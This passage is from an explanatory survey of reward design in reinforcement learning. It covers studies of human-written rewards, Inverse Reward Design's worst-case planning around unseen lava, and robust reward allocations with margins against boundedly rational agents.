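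Some of this comes from a change of goal, because changing the discount can change which policies are optimal for an altered reward. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal, and the correlation between the two learning rates was only 0.11. Chance also makes rankings based on ten runs each less reliable, but the most extreme differences held up in a thousand further runs. With one reward, the agent spent about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

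Booth and colleagues also compared learning algorithms in the world where Singh and colleagues had found a large gain from altering a Q-learner's reward. They used 107 rewards that the participants had written. An altered reward did better than the task reward for Q-learning and a deep Q-network, but the task reward was the best of the 107 for PPO and A2C.

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learner, and to retune the second version for each new learner. Sorg's best rewards in Fish-or-Bait similarly changed with the agent's lifetime. Retuning takes a lot of computation. Each deep learning run in the study took between 3 and 11 minutes, so one run for each of the 5,196 rewards would take between 11 and 40 days on a single machine. But comparing two algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them favours that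 algorithm.

### When the environment changes

The participants' rewards were also sensitive to the layout of the world. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward shows why an altered reward can fail. It gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having one of the two needs and −0.05 for having both. An agent that stays at the water earns between 0.45 and 0.5 per step. In the small version of the grid, adjacent corners can be three steps apart, and an agent that walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and returns earns about 0.62 per step. Opposite corners can be nine steps apart. At that distance, the agent becomes thirsty before reaching the food on about 60% of its trips and averages about 0.39 per step, so it earns more by staying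 at the water and never eating.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and only for the environment in which she designed it. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map contains no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it.

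Let w* be the weights of the task reward, with one weight for each feature, such as steps on grass or steps on lava. The designer writes different weights, w̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that a robot pursuing w̃ collects on the training map, so that w*·φ̃ is its task return there. The method assumes that the designer picks w̃ with a probability proportional to

exp(β w*·φ̃)

where a larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot then works backwards from w̃ to the probability of each possible w*, using Bayes' rule.

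The training map has no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer writes. Her choice of w̃ is therefore equally likely whether the task reward penalises lava heavily or not at all, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before seeing w̃.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty about the reward. Suppose it thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and avoiding one square of lava takes a detour that lowers its reward by 2. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. In that case the lava gives −10 and the detour gives −2, so the robot takes the detour.

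In the simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that followed the designed reward as written entered the lava more often than those that used the new method. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, and one of the readings resembled the target's. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

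In harder tests, the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the designed reward depended directly on these measurements. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method has to solve many planning problems. They tested it on simulated design errors, not on rewards people had written. The method also assumes that the designer expects the robot to plan almost optimally. If a designer adds a bonus because her agent explores badly, this assumption is false, and the method may infer that she values exploration for its own sake.

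The optimal reward problem assumes that the agent is limited, while inverse reward design assumes that the designer is. A designer who knows the task reward doesn't need the agent to guess it. If she knows which new environments to test, she can run the agent in them and measure how much task reward it earns. If she uses a potential, the theorem also holds in every environment, because it doesn't depend on where the agent's actions lead. But a potential based on distances in an old maze may direct the agent into a dead end in a new one and slow its learning.

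### When the designer misjudges the agent

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces many badly specified rewards to users' wrong beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to predict what it will do. The task reward offers some protection against such mistakes, because any policy within δ of optimal by that reward loses at most δ on the task. This also holds after potential-based shaping. With other altered rewards, two policies can score equally on the internal reward but very differently on the task reward.

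*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a designer tries to influence an agent that has goals of its own. In a small grid, the agent can reach a goal worth 3 or one worth 2. The designer earns 1 if the agent passes through a certain square on the way to the goal worth 2, and she can place a reward of up to 1 on that square. If she places the full amount, both routes are worth 3 to the agent, and her payoff is 1 or 0 depending on how the agent breaks the tie.

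With a budget of 1.5, she could place 1.5 on the square and make her preferred route better by 0.5. She would then get her payoff even if the agent valued the bait at slightly more than 1. Wu and colleagues call this slack a margin and show how to find the allocation with the largest one. In problems like this one, where the designer only wants the agent to reach squares that can hold bait, an allocation with a margin exists exactly when she can achieve her best payoff without using her whole budget.

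They also prove a bound for agents that choose somewhat randomly. If τ measures the randomness and |A| is the number of actions, an optimal allocation with a margin gives the designer at least

1 − 2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))

of the payoff she would get from a perfectly rational agent. Here b is the agent's loss, by its modified reward, when it switches from its best policy to the best of its inferior fixed plans. A designer should therefore make the behaviour she wants clearly better for the agent, not just slightly better.

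The bound is useful only for agents that are very nearly optimal. With four actions, a discount of 0.9, b = 0.1 and τ = 0.001, it guarantees 72% of the payoff. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated attackers, whom a defender tries to lure to fake targets. On a 6 × 6 grid, the defender's predicted payoff against a perfectly rational attacker was 0.433 with both the standard allocation and the one with a margin. Against an attacker with τ = 0.001, the payoff fell to 0.324 with the standard allocation but stayed at 0.433 with the margin. The two allocations differed by less than 10% at each fake target.

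These experiments show how much a designer can lose by tuning a reward to a slightly inaccurate model of the agent. They don't show an altered reward doing worse than the task reward, because the attackers never pursued the defender's task reward.

A margin didn't protect the defender against a much less rational attacker. On a 10 × 10 grid with τ = 0.1, the allocation with the largest margin gave her a payoff of 0.001, while a defender who knew τ could have chosen one that gave 0.194. A designer who trains her own agent can discover this gap by testing different rewards on it, but a defender usually can't run trials on her attacker.
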